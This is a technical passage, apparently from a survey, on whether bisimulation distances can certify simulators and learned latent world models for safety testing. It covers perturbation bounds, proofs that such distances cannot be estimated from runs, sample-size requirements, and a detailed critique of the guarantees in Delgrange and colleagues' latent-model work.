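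If two states remain bisimilar under all sufficiently small changes to the transition probabilities, they remain bisimilar under changes of any size that add no transitions. This happens when all their runs produce the same single label sequence, or when the runs always produce the same labels until they meet in a common state. Two machines that can only work forever satisfy this condition, so a simulator of such a machine is vulnerable only to a missing transition. Two coins tossed forever do not satisfy it, so a coin's simulator is vulnerable to any error in its probabilities.

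Fatmi and colleagues tested this stricter equivalence on 151 model instances with up to 14 million states. In half of them, it gave the same reduced model as ordinary bisimilarity. An engineer who knows all the possible transitions can use such a reduction without knowing their probabilities. For a physical environment, however, an engineer can rarely learn all the possible transitions from data alone. For example, the 5,000-step record contains no failure even though the machine can fail.

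For runs that end, ε-bisimulation gives a simple bound on the distance. Suppose that the simulator's total error is at most ε in each step and that no mismatch can occur after the end of a run. A first mismatch at a given step is possible only if the simulated run is still going, so its probability is at most ε times the probability that the run has lasted that long. Adding these probabilities over all steps gives

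d ≤ ε · L,

where L is the mean length of a simulated run. The machine with a job has a mean simulated run of 100 steps, so the bound is 0.01, compared with a true distance of 0.0099. For a fair coin tossed until it lands tails, L is 2 and the bound is 2ε. Engineers can measure L in the simulator, but for systems that run indefinitely it is infinite.

### Long-run frequencies

For systems that fail and recover, the simulator can give a nearly correct long-run share of time in unsafe states even if the undiscounted distance is 1, provided that the influence of the chain's past states fades quickly enough.

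Let P be the real chain's transition matrix, and let μP be the distribution after one step from distribution μ. If the effect of the starting state vanishes over time, the chain's stationary distribution π, which satisfies π = πP, gives the long-run share of time it spends in each state. Let ‖μ − ν‖ be the largest difference between the probabilities that μ and ν assign to the same set of states.

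The contraction rate κ measures how slowly the effect of the chain's starting state fades. It is the largest difference between the chain's distributions after one step, taken over all pairs of starting states. If κ is 0.9, two copies of the chain can be coupled so that, wherever they start, they land in the same state after one step with probability at least 0.1.

For any two distributions,

‖μP − νP‖ ≤ κ · ‖μ − ν‖.

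To see this, we can couple μ and ν so that the starting states differ with probability ‖μ − ν‖. If the starting states are equal, the next states can be equal too. If they differ, the next states can be coupled to differ with probability at most κ.

Now let the simulator have transition matrix P̂ and stationary distribution π̂, and let its total error in a step be at most ε from every state. Then

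‖π̂ − π‖ = ‖π̂P̂ − πP‖
≤ ‖π̂P̂ − π̂P‖ + ‖π̂P − πP‖
≤ ε + κ · ‖π̂ − π‖,

and therefore

‖π̂ − π‖ ≤ ε / (1 − κ).

The number κ is also called Dobrushin's coefficient or the ergodicity coefficient. *Response and Sensitivity Using Markov Chains* (2019) describes it as a condition number, a measure of how strongly small errors affect the result. *Perturbation theory and uniform ergodicity for discrete-time Markov chains* (2020) extends bounds of this type beyond finite and countable chains.

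In each row of the table below, ε is 0.0001 and the undiscounted distance is 1. The simulated machine never fails, but its repair probability is correct.

| Real process | κ | Bound on the difference in long-run frequency | True difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased coin, compared with a fair one | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Machine, repairs take 100 steps on average | 0.9899 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Machine, repairs take 10,000 steps on average | 0.9998 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
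| Machine, no repairs | 0.9999 | 1 | 1 |

Each toss of the coin is independent of earlier tosses, so the model's error does not accumulate. The machine stays broken after a failure until someone repairs it, so the same model error is more serious when repairs are slower.

The same reasoning applies to the probability of being in an unsafe state at a given step. If both chains start in the same state, the difference after each step is at most ε plus κ times the previous difference, so it never exceeds ε/(1 − κ). If repairs take 100 steps on average, the probability that the machine is out of order at step 10,000 differs between the chains by at most 0.0099, but the probability that it has failed at least once by then differs by 0.632.

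The bound treats all errors of size ε alike, although some matter far more than others. Adding a failure probability of 0.0001 to the simulator raises the long-run share of failed time from 0 to 0.0099. After that, raising the repair probability from 0.01 to 0.0101 changes the share by only about 0.0001. *Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains* (Thiede, Van Koten and Weare, 2014) gives bounds that account for these differences and are no harder to compute than the stationary distribution. These bounds limit the relative error, which is more informative than ε/(1 − κ) when the unsafe states are rare.

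The contraction rate can also be 1 for a chain that does forget its past, as *Perturbed Markov Chains and Information Networks* (2019) points out. For example, if a warehouse robot can only move to a neighbouring position, two copies that start far apart cannot land in the same place after one step. This can be fixed by considering several steps at once. If κₘ is the contraction rate over m steps, the same derivation gives a bound of mε/(1 − κₘ). If two copies can be brought together within 50 steps with probability at least 1/2, for instance, the long-run frequencies differ by at most 100ε.

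For continuous time, Spork and colleagues note that quasi-lumpability is best suited to long-run properties and works poorly for deadlines. In *Ergodicity coefficient and perturbation bounds for continuous-time Markov chains*, Mitrophanov (2005) used the ergodicity coefficient to derive perturbation bounds for continuous-time chains, and also bounded how much the coefficient changes when the chain does.

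### Whether the contraction rate can be known

Nobody can compute κ for a real environment whose transition probabilities are unknown, and observed runs may be misleading. If the environment switches between two modes every 100,000 steps on average, a 5,000-step run will usually show only one of them, and the effect of past states will appear to fade much faster than it does.

However, the derivation works equally well with the simulator's contraction rate κ̂. Splitting the difference the other way gives

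‖π̂ − π‖ ≤ ‖π̂P̂ − πP̂‖ + ‖πP̂ − πP‖ ≤ κ̂ · ‖π̂ − π‖ + ε,

so the bound becomes ε/(1 − κ̂). For a small simulator, engineers can calculate κ̂ exactly. For a world model that predicts camera images, they would have to prove a bound on it, since they can't check every pair of states.

This version also needs less accuracy from the simulator, because ‖πP̂ − πP‖ is at most the average one-step error, weighted by how often the real system visits each state. A large error in a state that the real system almost never enters therefore adds little to this term.

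The remaining difficulty is knowing the simulator's error, including in states that the data do not cover. The machine's record contains no failures, and therefore no repairs. Suppose the engineers assume that repairs take 100 steps on average, but they really take 1,000. The simulator has κ̂ = 0.99. If the engineers consider only the error in the working state, they take ε to be 0.0001 and conclude that the machine is out of order at most 1% of the time, when the true figure is about 9%. The formula is still correct, but the simulator's error in the failed state is 0.009, so the valid bound is 90%.

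## Estimating the distance from observed runs

The bounds in the previous sections start from a known distance or a known one-step error. Nobody knows either for a real environment, so the second premise of the case for certification depends on whether engineers can bound one of them from data. That depends on whether they see the environment's complete state at every step or only the labels of its runs, and on whether they can return it to an earlier state.

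### Why runs cannot confirm a small distance

Suppose engineers can start the real environment, record the labels of a run, and stop whenever they like. In *Linear Distances between Markov Chains*, Daca, Henzinger, Křetínský and Petrov asked which distances can be estimated with this access. An estimation procedure may use as many finite runs of both processes as it needs, but it must stop with probability 1 and return an interval of width at most δ that contains the true distance with probability at least 1 − α. It is also given a lower bound p_min > 0 on the probability of every possible transition.

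They proved that no such procedure exists for the total variation distance, for any δ below 1 and any α below 1/2. The interval from 0 to 1 always contains the distance, and the theorem means that no procedure can reliably give a narrower one.

The proof is by contradiction and uses two coins. The simulator tosses a fair coin forever, and the real environment tosses a coin that lands tails with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is unknown and may be 0. The distance is 0 if τ is 0, and 1 otherwise. An interval narrower than 1 cannot contain both 0 and 1, so a procedure that returns such an interval containing the distance also decides whether the real coin is fair.

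1. Run the procedure on a fair coin. It answers "fair" with probability at least 1 − α. Because it stops with probability 1, there is a number q such that it stops within q tosses with probability at least 1/2 + α. It therefore answers "fair" within q tosses with probability at least (1 − α) + (1/2 + α) − 1 = 1/2.
2. With a fair coin, all 2^q sequences of q tosses are equally likely, so at least half of them lead to the answer "fair".
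3. Now run the procedure on a slightly biased coin. Each sequence of q tosses has probability at least (1/2 − τ)^q, so the answer is "fair" with probability at least 2^(q−1) · (1/2 − τ)^q = (1 − 2τ)^q / 2.
4. As τ goes to 0, this approaches 1/2, which is more than α. For some small bias, the procedure is therefore wrong more often than α allows.

For example, if α is 0.05 and q is a million, a bias of 0.000001 is small enough, because the test then gives the wrong answer with probability at least 0.068, which exceeds α. A longer test has the same problem at a smaller bias.

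Knowing p_min does not help, because both sides of the coin have a probability near 1/2 and no transition is missing. Knowing the simulator completely does not help either, since the proof already allows unlimited tosses of the fair coin. The same proof applies to the undiscounted bisimulation distance d, because d between these coins is also either 0 or 1.

A certificate needs only an upper bound on the distance, but the coin example rules that out too. Suppose a procedure reports an upper bound below 1 with probability greater than α when the real coin is fair. The report depends on finitely many tosses, and a small enough bias barely changes their probabilities, so the procedure would still report such a bound with probability greater than α when the coin is slightly biased and the true distance is 1. Enough tosses of a biased coin do reveal the bias. Without further assumptions, runs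 can therefore show that a simulator is far from reality in this sense, but not that it is close.

### What runs can estimate

The events that separate the two coins depend on the number of tails in longer and longer runs. We may be able to estimate a distance that leaves out such events, and *Linear Distances between Markov Chains* identifies several.

The finite-trace distance is the largest difference in the probability of any single finite label sequence. For the coins, it is only about τ. If all safe states have the same label, "no failure within k steps" is a single sequence, so the distance bounds the error in the probability of failure by any deadline and, in the limit, of failure at any time. It does not bound the error in the probability of more than three emergency stops, because many sequences fit that description.

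The estimate relies on the fact that long sequences lose probability whenever the chain has a real choice, so only sequences that settle into a fixed repeating pattern stay likely. For chains with at most n states and a tolerance of ε, it is enough to examine sequences of up to

k = n² · ⌈ln ε / ln(1 − p_min^(n²))⌉ + 2n

labels, where the brackets mean rounding up. For the two-state machine, with p_min = 0.0001 and ε = 0.01, k is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The result shows that estimation is possible in principle, but the method is useless in practice.

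**Properties that a small automaton can check.** An automaton is a finite-state machine that reads the labels one at a time. Checking "a failure occurs" takes two states, and checking "every alarm leads to a shutdown" takes a few more. There are finitely many automata of a given size, so a procedure can estimate the difference for each and take the largest. The paper calls this algorithm naive. Checking "failure within 1,000 steps" takes about 1,000 states for counting, and there are far too many automata of that size to try them all.

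An "eventually always" property is one like "the system eventually stays in safe states forever", and an "infinitely often" property is one like "the robot returns to its charger again and again". Both kinds depend only on which set of states a run ends up in for good. They cover permanent breakdowns, including the machine's, but not a single collision from which the system recovers.

The distance over all events can be estimated if the transition probabilities have a known finite precision. For example, if every probability has exactly two decimal places, an engineer can estimate each one to within 0.005, round to recover the exact chain, and then apply the algorithms for known chains. This could work for a software protocol that draws its own random numbers, but not for physical processes such as wear and weather, whose probabilities aren't limited to two decimal places.

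An engineer may also want the value of just one property. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) sets out what each kind of property requires.

| Quantity to estimate | Knowledge needed besides runs |
|---|---|
| Probability of failure within k steps | None |
| Probability of failure ever | p_min |
| Long-run share of time in unsafe states | p_min |
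| Largest difference over all events | Exact precision of the probabilities |

All the untimed safety properties are therefore estimable one at a time, even though the distance that would cover them together is not.

### What a smallest probability is worth

To estimate "failure ever" from finite runs, one has to know when a run can no longer fail. Daca and colleagues consider a run that has entered a set of two states and keeps moving between them. If any exit would be taken with a probability of at least 0.01 per visit, the probability of missing it on 500 visits is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. After about 500 visits to each state, one can therefore be 99% confident that the run will never leave. An earlier method fixed the length of the test in advance, and the computation it required grew exponentially with the number of states.

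The argument requires the observer to recognise the states, and it depends entirely on p_min. Daca and colleagues call p_min a light assumption in many realistic settings, such as chemical systems with known bounds on reaction rates. It is a strong assumption about the real environment in a safety test, because it rules out any failure rarer than p_min, which is often what the test is supposed to establish. Suppose a machine fails with probability 0.0001 per step, but the engineers assume a p_min of 0.01. They have a 95% chance of seeing 500 steps without a failure, and they would then conclude with 99% confidence that the machine never fails. With the correct p_min of 0.0001, they would need about 46,000 steps without a failure to reach the same confidence.

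### Saving a state and restarting from it

Bisimulation distance compares what can happen next from each intermediate state, and the labels of complete runs may not contain this information. In the cracked-parts example, a part's outcome is determined on arrival in the simulator but only at the last step in reality. The distance between the two processes is 1/2, yet no one could distinguish them from the labels of any number of runs.

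An engineer who can save a state would detect the difference quickly by stopping a run after the part has arrived, saving the state, and restarting from it 20 times. In the simulator, either all 20 runs fail or none do, while in reality about half fail and the probability of 20 identical outcomes is 0.000002. *Linear Distances between Markov Chains* points out that testing for bisimulation in general requires arbitrarily many such restarts, including restarts from states saved during the restarted runs.

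A learned simulator allows this because its state is data that a program can copy. Some real environments do too, such as software inside a virtual machine. A physical part, a road junction or a patient cannot be copied. Using another part of the same type is a poor substitute because it may differ in the respect that matters.

Observing the complete state also provides the information, because in a Markov process every visit to a state is as informative as a restart from it. If an X-ray showed the cracks, the engineers could count how often cracked and uncracked parts fail. But the observation must contain everything relevant, and a camera image, for example, does not show the wear in a bearing.

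The undiscounted distance cannot be estimated even with this access. The impossibility proof uses coin tosses, and it still holds because the label of a tossed coin is its complete state and restarting the coin only produces another toss.

### Estimating the discounted distance

Discounting removes this obstacle because differences in the distant future hardly count. In each round, the estimator that Calo and colleagues published in 2025 takes one observed state transition from each chain, drawn at a random time that favours early steps. Engineers can obtain such a transition by starting a run and stopping it at each step with probability 1 − γ, so they need to reset the environment to its starting state but not to arbitrary states. The estimator uses the two transitions to slightly adjust a candidate coupling and a set of penalties for violating the coupling's constraints. After the last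 round, it outputs the average of the candidate couplings.

For chains with m and n states, the estimate is within ε of the true distance with probability at least 1 − α after a number of rounds proportional to

(mn(m + n) + (m + n) · ln(1/α)) / ((1 − γ)² ε²).

For the machine and its simulator, with γ = 0.999, ε = 0.01 and α = 0.05, this is about 3 × 10¹¹, times a constant that the theorem does not specify. The bound for a deadline of 1,000 steps requires dividing by γᵏ, which raises the error from 0.01 to 0.027.

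The estimator is more practical for choosing between simulators. In one experiment, Calo and colleagues fixed a controller for a simulated pendulum, divided the pendulum's continuous state into bins, and compared the standard gravity of 9.8 with other values. The estimated distance was smallest at 9.8, even though the binned process was no longer exactly Markov. This is good evidence that the estimator can rank simulators, but a ranking does not measure how far the best simulator is from the real environment.

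*A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a different estimator, which draws a fixed number of successors for every state and action. That number grows as 1/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴). The formula's confidence term does not depend on how many probabilities are estimated, so a guarantee that all the estimates hold at once needs a correction for how many there are.

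### Why a computed distance is not a certificate

One way to estimate the distance is to fit a chain to the real runs and compute that chain's exact distance from the simulator. If the distance is undiscounted, small errors in the fitted probabilities can make the estimate far too high or far too low.

For a fair coin, the estimated distance is almost certain to be too high. A million real tosses give exactly 500,000 tails with a probability of only about 0.0008, and any other count gives a perfect simulator the worst possible score, 1. For the machine, the estimate is too low whenever the record contains no failure. A new record that was not used to build the simulator does not solve this problem, because it has a 0.61 probability of containing no failure.

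In *Approximate Bisimulation Minimisation*, Kiefer and Tang (2021) explain why high scores are so common. Two states have an undiscounted distance below 1 only if they can reach, through the same labels, two states that are exactly bisimilar. Estimated probabilities rarely match exactly, so states are usually exactly bisimilar only where the process has no randomness left. They therefore merge states that a small change in the probabilities would make bisimilar. In their experiments, merging these states in models with slightly wrong probabilities recovered the structure of the reduced exact model.

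A distance is even weaker evidence when it was used as a training target, as in the 2026 method of Calo and colleagues. Training makes the estimate small on the training data, including where those data are unrepresentative.

A valid interval has to account for every environment consistent with the data. The engineers would find all transition probabilities compatible with the record at confidence 1 − α, then report the largest distance between the simulator and any of these environments. For the coin, this distance is always 1. The continuity test of Fatmi and colleagues gives no numerical bound to use instead.

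The same method gives useful results for quantities that change gradually with the probabilities. Examples are the k-step bound 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, the bound ε · L for runs of mean length L, and the bound ε/(1 − κ̂) for a simulator with contraction rate κ̂. For each, the engineers only need an upper limit on the one-step error ε.

### How many visits a bound takes

Suppose a state has been visited n times without a failure. If each visit leads to failure with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls below 0.05 once p exceeds about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. At 95% confidence, the data therefore rule out only failure probabilities above about 3/n. Ruling out probabilities above 0.00001 takes about 300,000 visits to the state, and as many trials of each action the policy might take there.

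The record of 5,000 clean steps excludes only failure probabilities above 0.0006 per step. At that rate, the machine would fail within 1,000 steps with probability 0.45, so a certificate based on this record would need an η of 0.45. This bound is valid, since the true difference is 0.095, but it is much too large to be useful. The certificate imagined at the start, with η = 0.003 over 1,000 steps, would require about a million clean steps.

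The real machine would fail about 100 times in a million steps. The engineers would then have to include failure in the simulator and estimate its probability. By the usual normal approximation, estimating a probability of 0.0001 to within 0.000003 at 95% confidence takes about 43 million steps. Estimating a rare failure's probability to a given absolute accuracy therefore takes far more data than ruling out a failure that never happens.

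The limit of 3/n applies to a set of outcomes chosen in advance, such as all unsafe successors, not to the set of all outcomes missing from the record. If a state has a million equally likely successors, 5,000 visits leave more than 99% of the probability on successors that were never observed.

To bound the error for all sets of successors at once, we can use Hoeffding's inequality. For a single set A, the observed frequency exceeds the true probability by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²). A state with S possible successors has 2^S sets of successors, so the probability that this happens for any of them is at most 2^S · exp(−2nε²). Considering only excesses is enough, because a frequency that is too low for one set is too high for its complement. Setting the result equal to α gives

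n = (S · ln 2 + ln(1/α)) / (2ε²).

The table shows the number of visits to one state under one action, at 95% confidence.

| Error ε | Excluding an unseen failure | All sets, 10 successors | All sets, 100 successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 50,000 | 360,000 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 5 million | 36 million |
| 0.00001 | 300,000 | 50 billion | 360 billion |

At one visit per second, 300,000 visits take three and a half days, while 50 billion take about 1,600 years. Hoeffding's inequality is especially loose for rare outcomes, because it allows for as much random variation as a fair coin has. For the machine's failure probability, it would require about 200 billion steps, compared with 43 million for the normal approximation. Inequalities that use the variance narrow this gap.

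A certificate also needs all its bounds to hold at the same time. With m combinations of state and action, the engineers can allow each bound an error probability of α/m. If there are 1,000 combinations, they then need 990,000 visits to each, or about a billion in total, to rule out a probability above 0.00001 for a failure they never observed.

These figures assume that engineers can collect as many visits to each state as they need. In a single long run, the environment determines how often each state occurs. Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Learning of Ergodic Markov Chains*, show that the necessary length of the run depends on the long-run frequency of the rarest state and on how quickly the chain mixes, meaning how soon its state stops depending on where it started. If a dangerous state occurs once in a million steps, 300,000 visits to it take about 300 billion steps. When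 a controller chooses the actions, the necessary length also depends on how it chooses them. *Offline Estimation of Controlled Markov Chains* (2022) derives sample sizes for several kinds of controller and finds a trade-off between the amount of data and how strongly the process mixes.

For a machine this simple, using the distance to bound the failure probability takes as much data as testing the real machine directly. A million clean steps bound the one-step error at 0.000003 and hence the failure probability over 1,000 steps at 0.003. The same steps make up 1,000 clean runs of 1,000 steps, and applying the 3/n limit to these runs also gives 0.003. Bounding the one-step error helps when engineers want to reuse the data, because a bound that holds for every state and action holds for every policy, including those written later.

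Counting visits also requires states that recur. A robot with a camera almost never receives the same image twice, so nearly every state in its record appears only once, and the limits above are vacuous. Calo and colleagues leave open how to extend their 2025 estimator to infinite state spaces, and they expect an extension to require assumptions about structure. Engineers can pool data from similar images only if they assume that similar images have similar transition probabilities, and the bound is then only as reliable as that assumption.

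## Bounds for learned latent models

Counting visits to states fails when no observation recurs. A latent model deals with this by using a trained encoder to map each observation to one of a limited number of latent states. Another trained component predicts how likely each latent state is to follow another under a given action. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) bounds the bisimulation distance between such a model and the real environment, using only recorded runs. This is the closest attempt so far at the certificate described at the start.

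### One policy, two chains

One of their test problems is CartPole, in which a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The real state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and the speed of its tip. The encoder turns them into nine bits, so there are 512 latent states. Two of the bits are labels that record whether the cart's position and the pole's angle are safe. Training determines what the other seven represent.

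The policy must choose its actions from the latent state alone. In the real environment, the encoder maps each observation to a latent state before the policy acts, while in the latent model the policy acts on predicted latent states. Running the policy in both therefore gives two labelled Markov chains, and a model checker can compute the failure probability of the latent one.

Most trained policies are neural networks that use the full observation. Delgrange and colleagues therefore use distillation, training a copy that imitates the original but acts only on latent states. The guarantees hold for this copy, so engineers who deploy the original network cannot rely on them. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) avoids distillation by training a policy on the latent states from the start.

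### The transition loss

Judging a latent model by its one-step errors goes back to the DeepMDP framework, which Gelada and colleagues published in 2019. They defined a reward loss, which compares predicted and actual rewards, and a transition loss, which compares the predicted and actual distributions of the next latent state. Either loss can be global (the largest error over all states) or local (the average error over the states a given policy visits).

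Gelada and colleagues bounded the bisimulation distance only in terms of global losses, which engineers can rarely measure because doing so requires checking every state. Gelada and colleagues also assumed a deterministic environment to make the transition loss trainable. Delgrange and colleagues proved a bound in terms of local losses that also holds in stochastic environments. For properties that depend only on labels, this bound requires only the transition loss.

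Let φ(s) be the latent state that the encoder assigns to the real state s. If we take an action in s and encode the real successor, we get a distribution over latent states. The model predicts another distribution from φ(s) and the same action. The transition loss L is the total variation distance between the two, averaged over the states and actions that occur in the long run under the policy. (From here on, L stands for this loss and no longer for the mean length of a run.) The bound is

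average of d_γ(s, φ(s)) ≤ γL / (1 − γ).

To derive it, call the average distance D.

1. A real state and its latent state have the same label, so their distance is γ times the cheapest transport cost between their successors.
2. We can move probability in two stages. Moving it from each real successor s′ to its own latent state φ(s′) costs d_γ(s′, φ(s′)). In the long run, successors have the same distribution as current states, so this stage costs D on average.
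3. Moving it from the encoded successors to the predicted ones costs at most 1 for each unit of probability that has to move. The amount that has to move is L on average.

Therefore D ≤ γ(D + L), which rearranges to the bound.

The bound can be nearly exact, as in the machine example. Suppose repairs take 100 steps on average, and a simulator models repairs correctly but never simulates a failure. The real machine works 99% of the time, so L is 0.000099. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.0098 and the true average distance is 0.00975.

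### Measuring the loss from a run

Since the real transition probabilities are unknown, engineers have to estimate L. At each step of a recorded run, Delgrange and colleagues take 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the latent state that actually followed, and they average these numbers over the run. The expected value of this average is never below L. Their sampling lemma states that, with probability at least 1 − α, the average is within u of its expected value after

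T = ln(4/α) / (2u²)

steps. The 4 allows for errors in both directions and for estimating the reward loss at the same time.

At γ = 0.99 the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, so a bound of 0.01 on the average distance requires a loss L of about 0.0001. Measuring the loss to within 0.0001 at 95% confidence takes about 220 million steps, or 51 days at 50 steps per second. The experiments in the 2021 paper used a margin of error u = 0.01, which takes about 33,000 steps at their confidence level of 99.5%. That margin is also multiplied by 99, so even a measured loss of 0 would have left a bound of 0.99.

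The figure of 220 million comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is again loose. By the 3/n limit, about 30,000 independent steps would be enough to exclude a loss above 0.0001, but only if the model gave probability 1 to every successor that occurred.

A more serious problem is that Hoeffding's inequality in this form requires independent samples, and consecutive steps are not independent. The proof of the sampling lemma uses ergodicity to justify counting each step as an independent draw "in the limit". Ergodicity means that the process settles into the same long-run behaviour wherever it starts. This ensures that the average eventually converges, but it does not make neighbouring steps independent.

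The lemma can therefore fail badly. In the earlier environment, which switches between two modes every 100,000 steps on average, suppose the loss is 0 in one mode and 0.2 in the other, so the long-run loss is 0.1. A run of 33,000 steps stays in a single mode with probability 0.72, and the estimate is then 0 or 0.2, an error of 0.1. According to the lemma, an error larger than 0.01 should have a probability of at most 0.005.

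If the environment restarts independently after each episode, and all episodes have the same length, engineers can treat each episode's average loss as one observation. Hoeffding's inequality then applies, but T counts episodes instead of steps, so they need 220 million episodes. For a single long run, they would need an inequality that allows for slow mixing.

### Results in five small environments

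Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on five standard control problems from OpenAI Gym, with between 512 and 65,536 latent states. Most of their models had transition losses between 1/5 and 3/5. They state that these losses bound the average bisimulation distance, but their theorem multiplies the loss by γ/(1 − γ). With that factor included, the bounds at γ = 0.99 are between 20 and 59, although the distance never exceeds 1.

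In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) report exact figures for a newer training method. The table adds the bound each loss implies at γ = 0.99. The last column gives the discounted failure probability they computed in the latent model.

| Environment | Failure | Latent states | Loss L | Bound on average distance | Discounted failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
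| CartPole | unsafe position or angle | 512 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | car does not reach the hilltop | 1,024 | 0.38 | 38 | 0 |
| Acrobot | arm does not reach the target height | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | no safe landing | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | episode ends outside the safe region | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53 | 0.035 |

All five bounds are vacuous. A bound below 1 requires γ < 1/(1 + L), which is 0.88 for LunarLander and 0.61 for Acrobot. Even at γ = 0.88, a failure at step 20 has a weight below 0.1.

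The failure probabilities are hard to interpret even within the model, because they are discounted. CartPole's 0.032 could mean a 4% chance of failing at step 20 or certain failure at step 343.

The models may be much more accurate than their bounds guarantee. Delgrange and colleagues compared the average total discounted reward from the starting state in the real environment and in the latent model. The differences ranged from 0.04 for LunarLander to 4.3 for Pendulum. If these figures use the reward scale that the theory assumes, the largest possible difference is 100, so the agreement is fairly good. But two models with the same average reward can have different failure probabilities.

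### Why a perfect model can have a large measured loss

A perfect model of a fair coin gives each side a probability of 1/2. Its measured loss is 1/2 on every flip, although its true loss L is 0. At γ = 0.99, the measured loss gives a bound of 49.5. With n equally likely successors, a perfect model has a measured loss of 1 − 1/n, so the method gives vacuous bounds in any strongly random environment, no matter how much data engineers collect.

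The measured loss can also favour the wrong model. In the machine's working state, it averages about 0.0002 for a perfect model and 0.0001 for the simulator that never fails. Both are valid upper bounds on the true losses, which are 0 and 0.0001, but choosing the model with the smaller measured loss means choosing the one that never fails. In general, the model that minimises the measured loss gives all its probability to the most likely successor and so ignores rare failures. This matters in practice because Delgrange and colleagues select their final models partly by measured loss.

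Environments such as CartPole have deterministic dynamics, so their losses have a different cause. Suppose the cart takes four steps to cross the region that one latent state covers. If the latent model's only input is the region, its best prediction is that the cart stays with probability 3/4 and leaves with probability 1/4. The loss is 1/4 on the three steps when the cart stays and 3/4 on the step when it leaves, an average of 3/8. Delgrange and colleagues recognise this effect. Because the real successor is certain, the measured loss equals the true loss, and the 3/8 is a real error of the latent model. Their suggestion that the true loss will often be lower than the measured one is right for random environments, but it does not apply here.

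A better estimator would have to tell these cases apart. Suppose an encoder gives all machine parts the same latent state, and half of them fail. If failure is random, a model that predicts 1/2 is perfect. If failure depends entirely on a scratch that the encoder ignores, the same model has a loss of 1/2. When no two parts are identical and engineers observe each one only once, the current estimator returns 1/2 in both cases. As with the cracked parts, engineers could distinguish the two cases only by restarting from a saved state.

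### What the assumptions exclude

Discounting is the easiest assumption to remove. If the real process starts in a state drawn from its long-run distribution and the latent model starts in the corresponding latent state, the kε bound from ε-bisimulation holds with the average loss L in place of ε. The labels of the two processes then differ within k steps with probability at most kL. This bound is about 2.7 times smaller than the best one the discounted distance gives for a long deadline. But to keep it at or below 0.01 over 1,000 steps, L still has to be at most 0.00001. With the measured losses, kL passes 1 after eight steps for LunarLander and after two for Acrobot.

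**The average over visited states** is a problem because a safety test usually begins in a particular state. Delgrange and colleagues bound the distance for a single state by dividing the average bound by the state's long-run frequency. If episodes last 200 steps, the starting state has a frequency of about 1/200, so the bound becomes 200 times larger. The earlier bound for runs that end also applies to the starting state and is much tighter. Under that bound, the labels differ at some point in the episode with probability at most mL, where m is the mean episode length. It does not cover a rare state in the middle of an episode, such as the moment when a pedestrian steps into the road.

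Ergodicity excludes processes that end permanently. If nobody repairs the machine, its long-run distribution puts all its weight on the failed state. The simulator correctly predicts that a failed machine stays failed, so L is 0 even though the simulator never predicts the failure. Delgrange and colleagues solve this by adding a labelled reset state between episodes and asking whether the system fails before the reset. The working states then count towards the average, but the result covers only the length of an episode.

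Exact labels are easy to obtain when safety is a threshold on a measured number, such as a pole angle of 0.15 radians. When a program has to recognise a collision in a camera image, the guarantee covers only what the program reports, so engineers would need a separate bound on how often it misses a collision.

The estimator works only with a discrete latent space. In a continuous space, a model normally gives probability 0 to any exact successor, so the measured loss would always be 1. A transport distance would be more sensible because it is small when the predicted successor is close to the real one, but estimating it from samples would require many successors from each real state, which a physical system can rarely provide.

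### Bisimulation as a training objective

Many researchers use bisimulation to train encoders because it encourages the encoders to discard details that affect neither rewards nor future behaviour, such as the background of an image. A low training loss does not by itself certify that the learned model preserves the real environment's safety properties.

A useless encoder can achieve a transition loss of 0. If it maps every observation to the same latent state, the model always predicts the next latent state correctly. Only the requirement that labels or rewards match rules this out. Such collapses occur in training. On CartPole, an early version of Delgrange and colleagues' method used only two latent states until they changed how training sampled the stored data.

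The training objective may also differ from the quantity in the theorem. The 2021 method minimises a substitute based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly one distribution predicts another. According to the paper itself, this does not necessarily give the theoretical guarantee. In 2023, Delgrange and colleagues put the transition loss itself into the objective, and they report that distillation became up to ten times faster.

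The newer model also corrects a fault in how the older one predicted label bits. In the paper's example, the next state is either a goal or unsafe, each with probability 1/2, but never both. A model that predicts the two bits independently gives probability 1/4 to a state that is both. The newer model avoids this by predicting each bit given the previous ones.

The training value of the loss is still not an upper bound. The 2023 method estimates a transport distance during training by teaching a second network to find the function that best separates real successors from predicted ones. Any admissible function gives only a lower bound on the distance, so a weak second network understates the model's error. Training also averages the loss over states that the original policy visits, while the theorem concerns states that the distilled policy visits. A certificate therefore requires a separate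 measurement on new runs of the final policy, with the model fixed.

### Later extensions

*Deep SPI* (2025) deals with policies that change during training. SPI stands for safe policy improvement, where "safe" means that a new policy performs no worse than the old one. The paper proves that improvement is possible if each update keeps the policy close to the previous one and the reward and transition losses are small. On Atari games, the resulting algorithm is competitive with PPO, a standard training method, and often better. The guarantee is relevant to certification because it covers an imperfect model and a slightly changed policy at the same time. But it applies to expected reward, and a policy can earn more reward while failing more often.

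In his 2026 proposal for "foundation world models", Delgrange suggests estimating the model's error continuously during operation. A verifier would report both whether the system meets its specification and how reliable the model is, and the estimated error would limit how far ahead the system may plan. If conditions changed, the certificate could then expire instead of silently becoming false. However, the proposal contains no new bound, and repeated updates make the statistics harder. If engineers recompute a certificate every day at 95% confidence, they should expect to issue a false one eventually unless they divide the allowed error among the updates.

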